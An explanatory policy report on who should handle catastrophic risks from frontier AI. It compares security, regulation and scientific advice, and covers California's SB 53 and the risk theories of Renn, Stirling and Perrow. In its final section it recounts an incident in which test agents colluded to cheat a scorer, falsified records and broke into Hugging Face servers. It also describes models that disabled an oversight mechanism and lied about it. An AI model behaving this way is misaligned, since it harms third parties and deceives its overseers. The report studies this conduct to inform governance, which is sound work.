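# Security, Regulation or Scientific Advice: Institutional Frameworks for Catastrophic Risks from Frontier AI

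## What are catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and what are the three ways of handling them?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model near the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions, summarise a contract and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs mostly did a single job, such as recognising faces. Few organisations can build frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

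The skills that make frontier AI models useful can also do damage. A model that writes good code can help write malicious code, and one that explains laboratory methods may help someone who wants to make a weapon. A government that takes the worst of these possibilities seriously has to decide who should handle them. It can give the job to security officials who deal with weapons and hostile states, to a regulator like those that approve medicines, or to a panel of scientists who first establish what is known.

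Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computer operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

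Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, though. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out that better data or algorithms can also produce a leading model. They defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. California chose a measurable definition based on computing power, and told its Department of Technology to reconsider it by January 2027 and every year after.

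### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. How large depends on who is drawing the line.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than one billion dollars in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Summaries of the law tend to blur these conditions. Brookings gives the casualty threshold as more than 50 deaths, though 51 serious injuries would also meet it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three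 kinds of incident as alternatives to the casualty threshold, though the law requires one of them in addition to the casualties or property damage.

Researchers have set the line far higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. On the study's scale, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. An incident that only just crossed California's casualty line would rank as "substantial", two steps below "catastrophic".

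The two definitions also equate lives and money at different rates. California's threshold is 50 casualties or one billion dollars, which works out to 20 million dollars per casualty. The Delphi study's threshold is a million deaths or 100 billion dollars, which works out to 100,000 dollars per death. Its financial threshold is therefore much easier to reach than its death threshold, and a single very costly cyberattack could cross it without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues concede that the two thresholds may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have thought mainly of the harm that was easiest to count. They also mention a forecasting tournament that set its threshold at 800 million deaths and produced much lower probabilities. A percentage chance of "catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the forecasters had in mind.

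*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines catastrophic and existential risks by how severe their consequences are and how hard they would be to reverse, without setting a numerical threshold. Casualty counts don't measure reversibility, which matters because a society can recover from a billion-dollar loss but may not recover from permanently losing control over its own institutions. However, a court would find this definition hard to apply.

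### Misuse, loss of control and failures spread across many systems

"Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm. The causes fall roughly into three groups, and the institutions that might prevent a catastrophe differ by group.

Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. The standard example is someone without laboratory training who gets a model to guide them through making a biological weapon. In their safety report, Bengio and Clare write that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help to novices. Bengio and Clare found it difficult to assess whether a novice could then get the materials and do the physical work.

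Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system acting outside what its developers or users authorised. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in the safety report, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The report reserves the term for a more extreme outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require a system with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the ability. SB 53 uses the broader sense, since a model that evades its developer's control counts as the third kind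 of incident even if engineers later recover it, as long as the casualties or damage are large enough.

The remaining group consists of failures spread across many systems, with no single model or user at fault. Suppose that dozens of banks hand their trading decisions to AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) built on the same two or three models, and that an unusual day in the markets leads all of them into the same mistake. Each bank's system might have passed every test on its own. Some researchers worry about correlated failures of this sort, though there is little evidence on them so far. The pressure that could lead there is easier to see. In Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, it takes the form of a dilemma: companies and governments that keep paying people to check AI decisions may lose out to rivals that stop. (The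 safety report calls risks from widespread deployment "systemic". The European Union's AI Act uses the same word for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the term needs care.)

These groups overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both deliberate weapon use and the inherent danger of the model's capabilities. A person could also instruct a system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

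A legal definition can exclude a whole group of cases without anyone quite deciding to. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 people but counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version lowered the threshold to 50 and kept only the single incident. The bank example would probably fall outside this definition. On a plain reading, so would a cyberattack that human hackers steered throughout with a model's help, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human supervision.

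### Framing, and why it matters who owns a problem

Framing a problem means presenting it as a certain kind of problem, which suggests who should handle it and how. For example, if a test found that a new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, a defence official, a regulator and a scientist could all be right about the facts and still frame the finding differently. The official may see a weapon that an enemy could steal. The regulator may see an unsafe product whose maker has not yet earned the right to sell it. The scientist may ask how the testers measured "useful" and whether anyone has repeated the result.

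The institution in charge of a risk brings its own budget, staff training, legal powers and habits about secrecy. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility for a risk into who is able to address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. For frontier AI these can be different parties, since developers know their models best but governments have the duty to protect the public. The study assigns much of the responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but it groups them into a single category, so its results cannot show which public body should act first.

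TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* points out that cyberattacks and weapons misuse are easy to assign to existing national security structures, so they often get attention before accountability, lost jobs or the concentration of power. The risks that are easiest to assign are not necessarily the greatest. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses "institutional fit" for the degree to which an institution matches the scale and character of its problem, and a risk that is assigned quickly may still go to an institution that fits it poorly.

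Frames also change. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American vice president, JD Vance, gave a speech at a summit in Paris the same month. According to The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025), "AI security" then replaced "AI safety" as the dominant way of talking about regulation. Scholars use the term "securitization" for the more general process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) traced this process in the language of American agencies, technical organisations and media.

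### The three frameworks

An institutional framework is the set of bodies, powers, procedures and standards of proof that a government uses to handle a problem. Security, regulation and scientific advice each have a long history outside AI.

The security framework treats the risk as a threat from adversaries, or as a danger to the nation on the same scale. Its familiar example is counter-proliferation, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of more hands. Governments agree on lists of sensitive goods that need an export licence, and intelligence services watch for buyers trying to evade these controls. In October 2003, acting on American and British intelligence, German and Italian authorities diverted a freighter called the *BBC China* to an Italian port and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya's secret nuclear programme. Officials could act quickly on partial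 information and keep their sources hidden because they did not have to prove a case in public first. The same conditions make mistakes hard to catch, as the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons had shown earlier that year. The think tank CNAS (2024) applied this framework to AI when it argued that catastrophic AI risks demand the attention of the national security community.

Regulation treats the risk as a by-product of a lawful business that must meet public standards, as in drug approval. In the United States, a company tests a new medicine on small groups of volunteers, then usually on hundreds or thousands of patients, and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration. The company carries the burden of proof. Congress required well-controlled trials in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. A standard review takes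 about ten months once the agency has accepted the file, and a recurrent complaint is that patients sometimes wait for a drug that works. Bengio and Hinton's 2024 paper cites medicines, finance and nuclear energy as proof that government oversight can reduce risk, and proposes that frontier developers should likewise have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Anderljung and colleagues write that such a regime would need a process for setting standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Many regulators do not require prior approval, and SB 53, which relies mainly on publication and incident reports, is a much lighter form of regulation than drug approval.

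Scientific advice treats the risk first as a question of fact. The familiar example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988. Its experts assess published research without doing new studies for the panel, state how confident they are in their findings, and submit a summary that government delegates approve line by line. The panel cannot make anyone cut emissions, and its full assessments appear about every five to seven years. It gives governments that disagree about policy an account of the facts that all of them have accepted. The nearest counterpart for AI is the International AI Safety Report, to which over 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its writers have full discretion over the text. The report appears yearly and makes no policy recommendations.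 Its stated purpose is to help with what its writers call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

| | Security | Regulation | Scientific advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar example | Counter-proliferation | Drug approval | The IPCC |
| Who decides | Political leaders, with defence and intelligence officials | A specialised agency acting under a statute, subject to the courts | Scientists judge the evidence; governments decide what to do |
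| What proof it needs | A credible threat, often on partial intelligence | Evidence that meets a standard set in advance, usually from the company | The weight of published research, with stated confidence |
| How open it is | Mostly secret | Public rules and decisions; trade secrets stay closed | Public reports based mainly on open literature |
| How fast it moves | Days to months | Months to years | About a year for the AI report, longer for the IPCC |
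| Which tools it uses | Export controls, sanctions, interdiction, classified testing | Licences, standards, audits, inspections, fines | Assessments, forecasts, warnings, research priorities |

These are typical cases, and each framework can have exceptions. For example, in December 2020 the Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the application, on less evidence than full approval requires.

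A government can also combine these approaches. California's legislators drew on a report by an expert working group, wrote binding duties for companies, and allowed those companies to redact passages of their published safety documents on national security grounds. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, groups cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control under "national security and public safety."

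The dispute is over which framework leads, because they require the same evidence to be handled in incompatible ways and whoever leads decides which requirement takes priority. If testers find that a model gives real help with a pathogen, security officials will want to classify the result. Scientists need to publish at least the method so that others can check it, and a regulator that wants to block the model's release needs a record that will stand up in court.

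## Which features of a risk should decide who handles it?

Researchers who study hazards such as nuclear reactors, food additives and floods have long asked how the nature of a risk should shape the way a government handles it. Much of their work concerns institutional fit, or how well an institution suits its task. CeSIA illustrates this with self-driving cars, which mainly endanger people on the road. Traffic safety agencies already exist to protect those people. Frontier AI, by contrast, affects national security, the economy and democratic politics at once. According to CeSIA, regulators often lack the expertise to evaluate advanced models, need better ways to coordinate, and work more slowly than the technology changes.

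We need to know which features of a risk matter to choose a better institution for it. Ortwin Renn looks at the state of knowledge and the amount of disagreement, Andy Stirling at exactly what people don't know, and Charles Perrow at how the hazardous system is built. Their theories link features of a risk to strategies, but none was developed for frontier AI or to choose between defence officials, regulators and scientific panels. Going from a strategy to an institution is therefore an inference that may be wrong.

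### Renn's four classes of risk

In 2005 the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit body that advises policymakers, published a framework that sorts risks into four classes according to what people know about a risk and how far they agree. Renn, a German sociologist, chaired the team that wrote it, and IRGC (2017) restates it.

A simple risk has clear causes and an uncontroversial remedy. Car accidents are the standard example, with compulsory seat belts as the remedy. An agency can handle such a risk through its usual routines, with help from industry experts.

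A complex risk has causes that are hard to identify and measure. A large electricity grid poses this kind of risk because a failure in one place can spread to water supplies and hospitals by routes nobody has mapped. For such risks, IRGC recommends bringing in outside scientists, relying on their models, and choosing measures that will still work if the models are somewhat wrong.

A risk is uncertain when the data on it are missing or poor, as with the release of new organisms before anyone has fully assessed their effects. For these risks, IRGC recommends precaution, which means limiting exposure and avoiding irreversible decisions, and resilience, which means making the exposed people and systems better able to cope with a surprise. Affected groups join the experts in deciding what to do.

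An ambiguous risk is one that people see in conflicting ways. Genetically modified crops were an example in Europe, where companies promoted the benefits and much of the public distrusted the companies' evidence. For such risks, IRGC recommends discussion among everyone whose interests or values are at stake, including civil society.

Each successive class of risk in Renn's scheme involves more participants, because more people should take part when less is known and disagreement is greater. Security institutions usually involve fewer people as alarm rises, so anyone who wants a security body to lead on an uncertain risk needs a justification from outside Renn's scheme.

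Most real risks fall into several classes, as IRGC acknowledges. It advises letting the dominant characteristic set the level of participation, but people can disagree about which characteristic dominates. A risk can also change class as knowledge grows.

### Stirling's grid

Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, considers separately how confident people are about the possible outcomes and how confident they are about the likelihood of each (*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, 2012).

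| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about likelihoods** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Not confident about likelihoods** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

In the "risk" cell, ordinary calculation works. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 50 people, the expected toll is 0.005 deaths a year, which an official can compare with the cost of a repair. Now suppose one engineer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, and nobody has the data to choose between them. The expected toll could be 0.005 or 0.5 deaths a year, and an average would hide the hundredfold disagreement. Stirling calls this condition uncertainty. He recommends methods that keep the spread visible, such as working through several scenarios or checking how much the answer changes with each assumption.

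Ambiguity, in Stirling's sense, is disagreement about outcomes. People who argue over genetically modified crops may have in mind human health, field ecology, small farmers' livelihoods or who owns the seed patents. Because they disagree about what counts as harm, the argument can continue even after the crops have been growing for years and their effects are known. Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has thought to list. Stirling mentions damage to the ozone layer and the family of brain diseases that includes mad cow disease, and says that in both cases people outside formal risk assessment noticed the early warnings first.

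Both schemes apply the word "ambiguity" to genetically modified crops, but they define it differently. IRGC's definition includes divergent views about how likely a harm is. If one expert puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1% and another at 10%, their dispute could make the risk ambiguous under IRGC's definition, which calls for a broad public discussion. Under Stirling's, it would be a case of uncertainty, because both experts agree on what an epidemic is. Stirling's scheme also has no cell for complexity, while IRGC's has no class for ignorance, though its advice on resilience is partly meant for surprises.

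Stirling treats his cells as descriptions of how people see their own knowledge, not as objective categories, so two competent people may put the same hazard in different cells. He also wants public involvement in all four cells, including the "risk" cell, where IRGC considers an agency and its industry experts sufficient.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A cooling pump stopped, and the backup water line was blocked because maintenance workers had left its valves shut. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each failure was minor, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

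Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces such events to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other outside the expected sequence, in ways operators can't see or can't understand in time. Tight coupling means the system has no slack, so each step triggers the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident, whatever the operators do. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

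Interactive complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In an interactively complex system, the people closest to the machine need the freedom to investigate and improvise, because no manual covers the combination of faults in front of them. Tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so everyone has to carry out drilled procedures immediately and on central orders. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

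Perrow's critics accept the difficulty but reject his conclusion. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which draws on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic and argues for engineering safety into the system as a whole. Researchers who spent time aboard American aircraft carriers in the 1980s found strict command, with a rule that even a junior sailor could call off a landing. But carrier crews repeat the same operation thousands of times, while an AI developer may replace its system within months. Perrow acknowledged that air traffic control had become safer by making its operations less complex and less tightly coupled, which suggests redesigning a system before arguing about who should command it.

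Interactive complexity favours experts and local operators, while tight coupling favours the kind of command that security bodies practise. *Mapping Interactions Within EU Food and Feed Risk Analysis* reviews research in which central plans suit the incidents that officials anticipated, while novel risks call for improvisation and more local authority. Some of the researchers it cites would give several agencies overlapping responsibilities, presumably so that one can catch what another misses. IRGC, however, lists overlapping and competing regulators among the causes of poor risk management. Overlap probably makes a problem easier to notice but harder to act on.

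### What these theories leave out

Unlike Perrow's reactor, a person who wants a weapon may study the inspectors and adapt to get past them. IRGC lists intentional harm, the time available and irreversibility as further dimensions of risk, but it bases its four strategies on the state of knowledge. Several features that could change the choice of institution therefore need separate treatment.

An adversary who adapts is the best reason for a security framework, because publishing a weakness also helps the attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches measures to intent. For deliberate harm, it lists checking customers, disrupting malicious users, protecting the model better, and treating the model as a technology with civilian and military uses. For accidents, it lists accountability and failure analysis. The measures against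 deliberate harm don't show that a security agency should be in charge, since bank regulators also require checks on customers. Secrecy also hurts defenders. Software companies often publish a flaw once a fix is ready, because customers who don't know about the flaw won't install the fix.

When a few firms hold most of the knowledge, the case for regulation is strong. A regulator can have legal power to demand documents, while a scientific panel that relies on published research sees only what the firms choose to publish. But the regulator also needs people who can interpret the documents. American bank supervisors could demand a great deal from the banks they oversaw before the financial crisis of 2007, yet the crisis still grew out of products that IRGC describes as opaque. Security agencies can also compel disclosure, but outsiders then have little chance of checking how the agencies interpret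 what they learn.

Speed can mean that a harm unfolds quickly or that the technology changes quickly. If a harm unfolds in minutes, the authority to act must be assigned in advance, which favours security bodies or automatic shutdown rules. Scientific advice can go wrong under such pressure. In 2009, after weeks of small tremors worried the Italian town of L'Aquila, officials called in a commission of experts. According to IRGC, the scientists explained that the evidence was uncertain, but the authorities told residents to stay calm. An earthquake struck six days after the meeting. A court convicted the commission's members of manslaughter, and higher courts later cleared the scientists.

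Rapid technical change calls for a different approach, since any fixed rule soon goes out of date. IRGC recommends planned adaptive regulation, in which a regulator schedules revisions from the start, monitors how the rule performs, and pays for research into what it doesn't yet know. American air quality standards and some European drug licensing work like this. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers, under which a specified capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access controls or an independent review. Triggers speed up the response, but they work only for foreseen events, so they do little about what Stirling calls ignorance.

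If a harm would be irreversible, that favours controlling the risk beforehand, through prior approval or security powers, since fines and lawsuits can't undo an epidemic. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Stirling describes how early technology choices crowd out the alternatives, with the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water reactor among his examples. A rule that only two or three companies can afford to meet might lock in an industry's structure in the same way.

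Renn and Stirling cover disagreement over values, but it fits none of the three frameworks well. Scientists can estimate a policy's effects but can't say whose interests should count for more, and security officials tend to end a debate by classifying the subject. A regulator that holds public hearings does better, though the basic choice belongs to elected politicians. After years of argument over genetically modified crops, the European Union let member states restrict or ban cultivation of crops it had authorised. That compromise is possible because a field of maize stays in one country, but it wouldn't work for an epidemic, which can cross borders.

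### Scarce knowledge supports opposite conclusions

If nobody knows how likely a harm is, it seems natural to ask scientists first, because research can show that a feared harm is impossible or that a neglected one is common.

The same lack of knowledge can justify restricting first. *The Idea of Precaution* examines the thesis that governments have a duty to prevent possible damage, or keep it within permissible limits, even when they know only that its probability is above zero. Taken literally, this would cover almost anything, since nearly every technology has some chance of doing damage. Banning a technology can also do damage, for example by delaying a medicine. The thesis needs some further condition, such as the size of the harm or the difficulty of reversing it. On synthetic biology, IRGC advised regulators not to simply prohibit whatever is uncertain. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public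 Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* describes a milder precaution, in which people accept that they can't eliminate the uncertainty and prepare to live with the risk.

Regulators ignored early signs that North Sea herring stocks were low, and the fishery collapsed in 1975 and stayed closed until 1981. When the warnings returned in 1995, regulators cut quotas quickly, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without another closure. IRGC credits a combination of scientific assessment and attention to the fishermen's concerns. By then the regulators also had the power to act on what they heard, and the scientists had an earlier collapse to learn from, which they usually lack with a new technology.

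Research may not settle the matter either. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, drawing on Stirling, points out that further learning often undermines what people thought they knew. Xavier responds to the evidence dilemma by rejecting both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation alone. Scarce knowledge is not enough to decide which institution should handle a risk, because the choice also depends on the harm. If the worst outcome is irreversible and research would take years, there is a good case for restricting the technology first. If the harm would be small and repairable, there is more reason to study it while people use the technology.

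The table gives the framework that each feature favours on its own, with the main weakness of the inference.

| Feature | Framework it favours | Why | Where the inference is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Scientific advice, with discretion for operators | Tracing causes takes expertise | Operators may have to act before experts agree |
| Unpredictability | Several bodies with overlapping duties | One may notice what another misses | Overlap slows decisions |
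| Scarce knowledge | Scientific advice or early restriction | Nobody can estimate the harm | It supports both answers |
| Tight coupling, fast harm | Security, or automatic rules | Nobody has time to deliberate | Drilled responses fail in new situations |
| Adaptive adversary | Security | Open information helps attackers | Defenders need information too |
| Knowledge held by a few firms | Regulation | The law can compel disclosure | The agency must understand what it receives |
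| Fast technical change | Regulation with planned revisions, informed by scientists | Fixed rules go out of date | Triggers cover only foreseen events |
| Irreversibility | Regulation with prior approval, or security | Penalties after the event come too late | Restrictions may also be hard to undo |
| Disagreement over values | Legislatures and open regulation | Expertise can't settle it | Open debate takes time |

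### Two AI risks under the schemes

Suppose testers find a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as intentional and linear, with a direct path from the model's capability to the release of an agent and then to mass casualties. If he is right about the path, the main difficulty is uncertainty rather than complexity, because nobody knows how many people would try or how often the model's help would make the difference. For mainly uncertain risks, Renn's scheme calls for precaution and resilience, which here might mean keeping the capability from unknown users and building up vaccine capacity. Stirling's grid also classes the risk as uncertain, since people know what an epidemic does but can't say how likely this one is.

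Both schemes would then bring in more participants, but an open meeting about which steps the model explains best would help an adversary. A government could openly discuss how much risk to accept while keeping the technical findings secret, though neither Renn's classes nor Stirling's cells would lead it to separate the two.

Suppose an AI agent being tested in an isolated computer environment escapes and starts using other machines. The agent, the test software, the network and the people watching can interact in unexpected ways, so Renn's scheme would class the risk as complex, and also as uncertain if few such cases exist. Its place in Stirling's grid depends on the question. If the testers run the agent a thousand times and count its escapes, they get a probability for a defined outcome, which belongs under "risk", at least for that environment. If they ask what an escaped agent might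 eventually do, they can't list the possible outcomes or their probabilities, so the answer belongs under "ignorance". Some observers may also see a harmless escape as a serious failure while others see it as a successful test, which is ambiguity in both senses of the word.

In Perrow's theory, the system could also be tightly coupled, because software acts faster than its supervisors. Someone would need the power to disconnect the agent immediately, and someone else would need the freedom to investigate what had happened. The case for treating this as a security problem is weaker than it is for the pathogen, since checks on customers won't stop an agent that no customer has used. That case would be stronger if the agent learned to evade its monitors, because it would then behave like an adversary.

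All of these placements involve judgement. Chin also rates the pathogen category's reach as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity, which is hard to accept for an epidemic.

### Do risk-based schemes hide value judgements?

Critics see this reliance on judgement as a fundamental flaw. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, examines laws such as the EU's AI Act, which sort AI systems into tiers by risk and regulate the upper tiers more strictly. Following the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists five tasks for such a regulator. It must decide who or what is at risk and what level of risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and allocate its resources by category. Science can help a great deal with the assessment, but deciding whose harm counts and how much is tolerable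 is political.

Fry argues that the language of risk makes such choices look technical, and that the choices tend to reflect dominant groups' views about whose interests matter. Europe's meat inspectors, for example, measure risk by the bacteria that could make consumers ill. This measure is useful but leaves out injuries to the workers who cut up the carcasses. Fry also objects that some AI harms are too uncertain to calculate, so calling them "risks" implies more knowledge than anyone has. Stirling similarly criticizes assessors who turn uncertainty into a single figure because their method requires one.

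Defenders of risk assessment have responded by making the values explicit. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that the US National Research Council, in *Understanding Risk*, urged assessors to start from the decision officials face and to include threats to economic well-being and to social, cultural and ethical values. IRGC added a "concern assessment", a systematic study of what people fear and care about, to accompany the technical assessment.

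This answers much of the objection about hidden choices but less of the objection about calculation, because a survey of people's fears doesn't supply a missing probability. IRGC and Stirling also still disagree about where values come in. IRGC wants to keep the people who assess a risk separate from those who decide what to do about it, so that each group is accountable for its own work. Stirling thinks a rigid separation is misleading, because assessors make value judgements as soon as they choose which harms to count.

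The critics are right that no scheme for classifying risks is neutral, but a minister who decides in private, with no published categories, also chooses whose safety counts, and the public has less chance to object. People can dispute California's threshold for a catastrophe because the legislature wrote it down.

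## How complex, unpredictable and poorly understood are frontier AI risks?

To use any of these schemes, a government has to know how complex, unpredictable or poorly understood a given risk is. For frontier AI, the evidence consists of one unusually well-documented accident, a record of forecasts, a few measurements and a large poll of experts, and it doesn't all support the same conclusion.

### An accident with many causes

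In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with the internet or with each other. Most of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off several of the safeguards in its commercial products.

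Some of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group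 Redwood Research.)

The agents cooperated mainly on deceiving the program that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check their records and reject flags obtained without a break-in. Hundreds of agents then worked on swapping the target program for an easier one, falsifying their records or interfering with the scoring. One agent handed out assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the group could learn from them.

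On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Other agents used them, hoping that test runs stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the records.

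Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

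Wijk and colleagues concluded that the aim was mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers online. It lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The behaviour stemmed partly from the models' training. One training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced agents for probing their surroundings. OpenAI believes that training some agents to work in teams led others, which had no tools for teamwork, to improvise their own. Missing safeguards also contributed. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, its ordinary product instructions and software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The internal software service also had a safety purpose, since it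 spared the agents from contacting public sites directly, but they used it to exchange messages and as their way out. This fits Perrow's warning that safeguards can create new kinds of accident.

OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The software service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders of the response still didn't understand the message board's significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

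In Perrow's terms, this system was interactively complex but not very tightly coupled, since people had weeks to notice the pattern and days to stop the attack. OpenAI later found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Someone who understood the June alert and had the authority to stop the run would have helped more than a faster chain of command.

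The complexity also hampered the investigation. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read that much, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They caught these agents making errors and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public material from their report. The broad sequence of events is well established, but the explanation of why the agents in the incident acted as they did is less certain.

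### Forecasts have missed in both directions

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since run a standing panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

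Tests that researchers designed to last have quickly become too easy for the best models. When the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the set saturated. Epoch had corrected many of the problems by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise.

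When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with supporting software that included features OpenAI had designed, so how surprising the improvement is also depends on the test setup.

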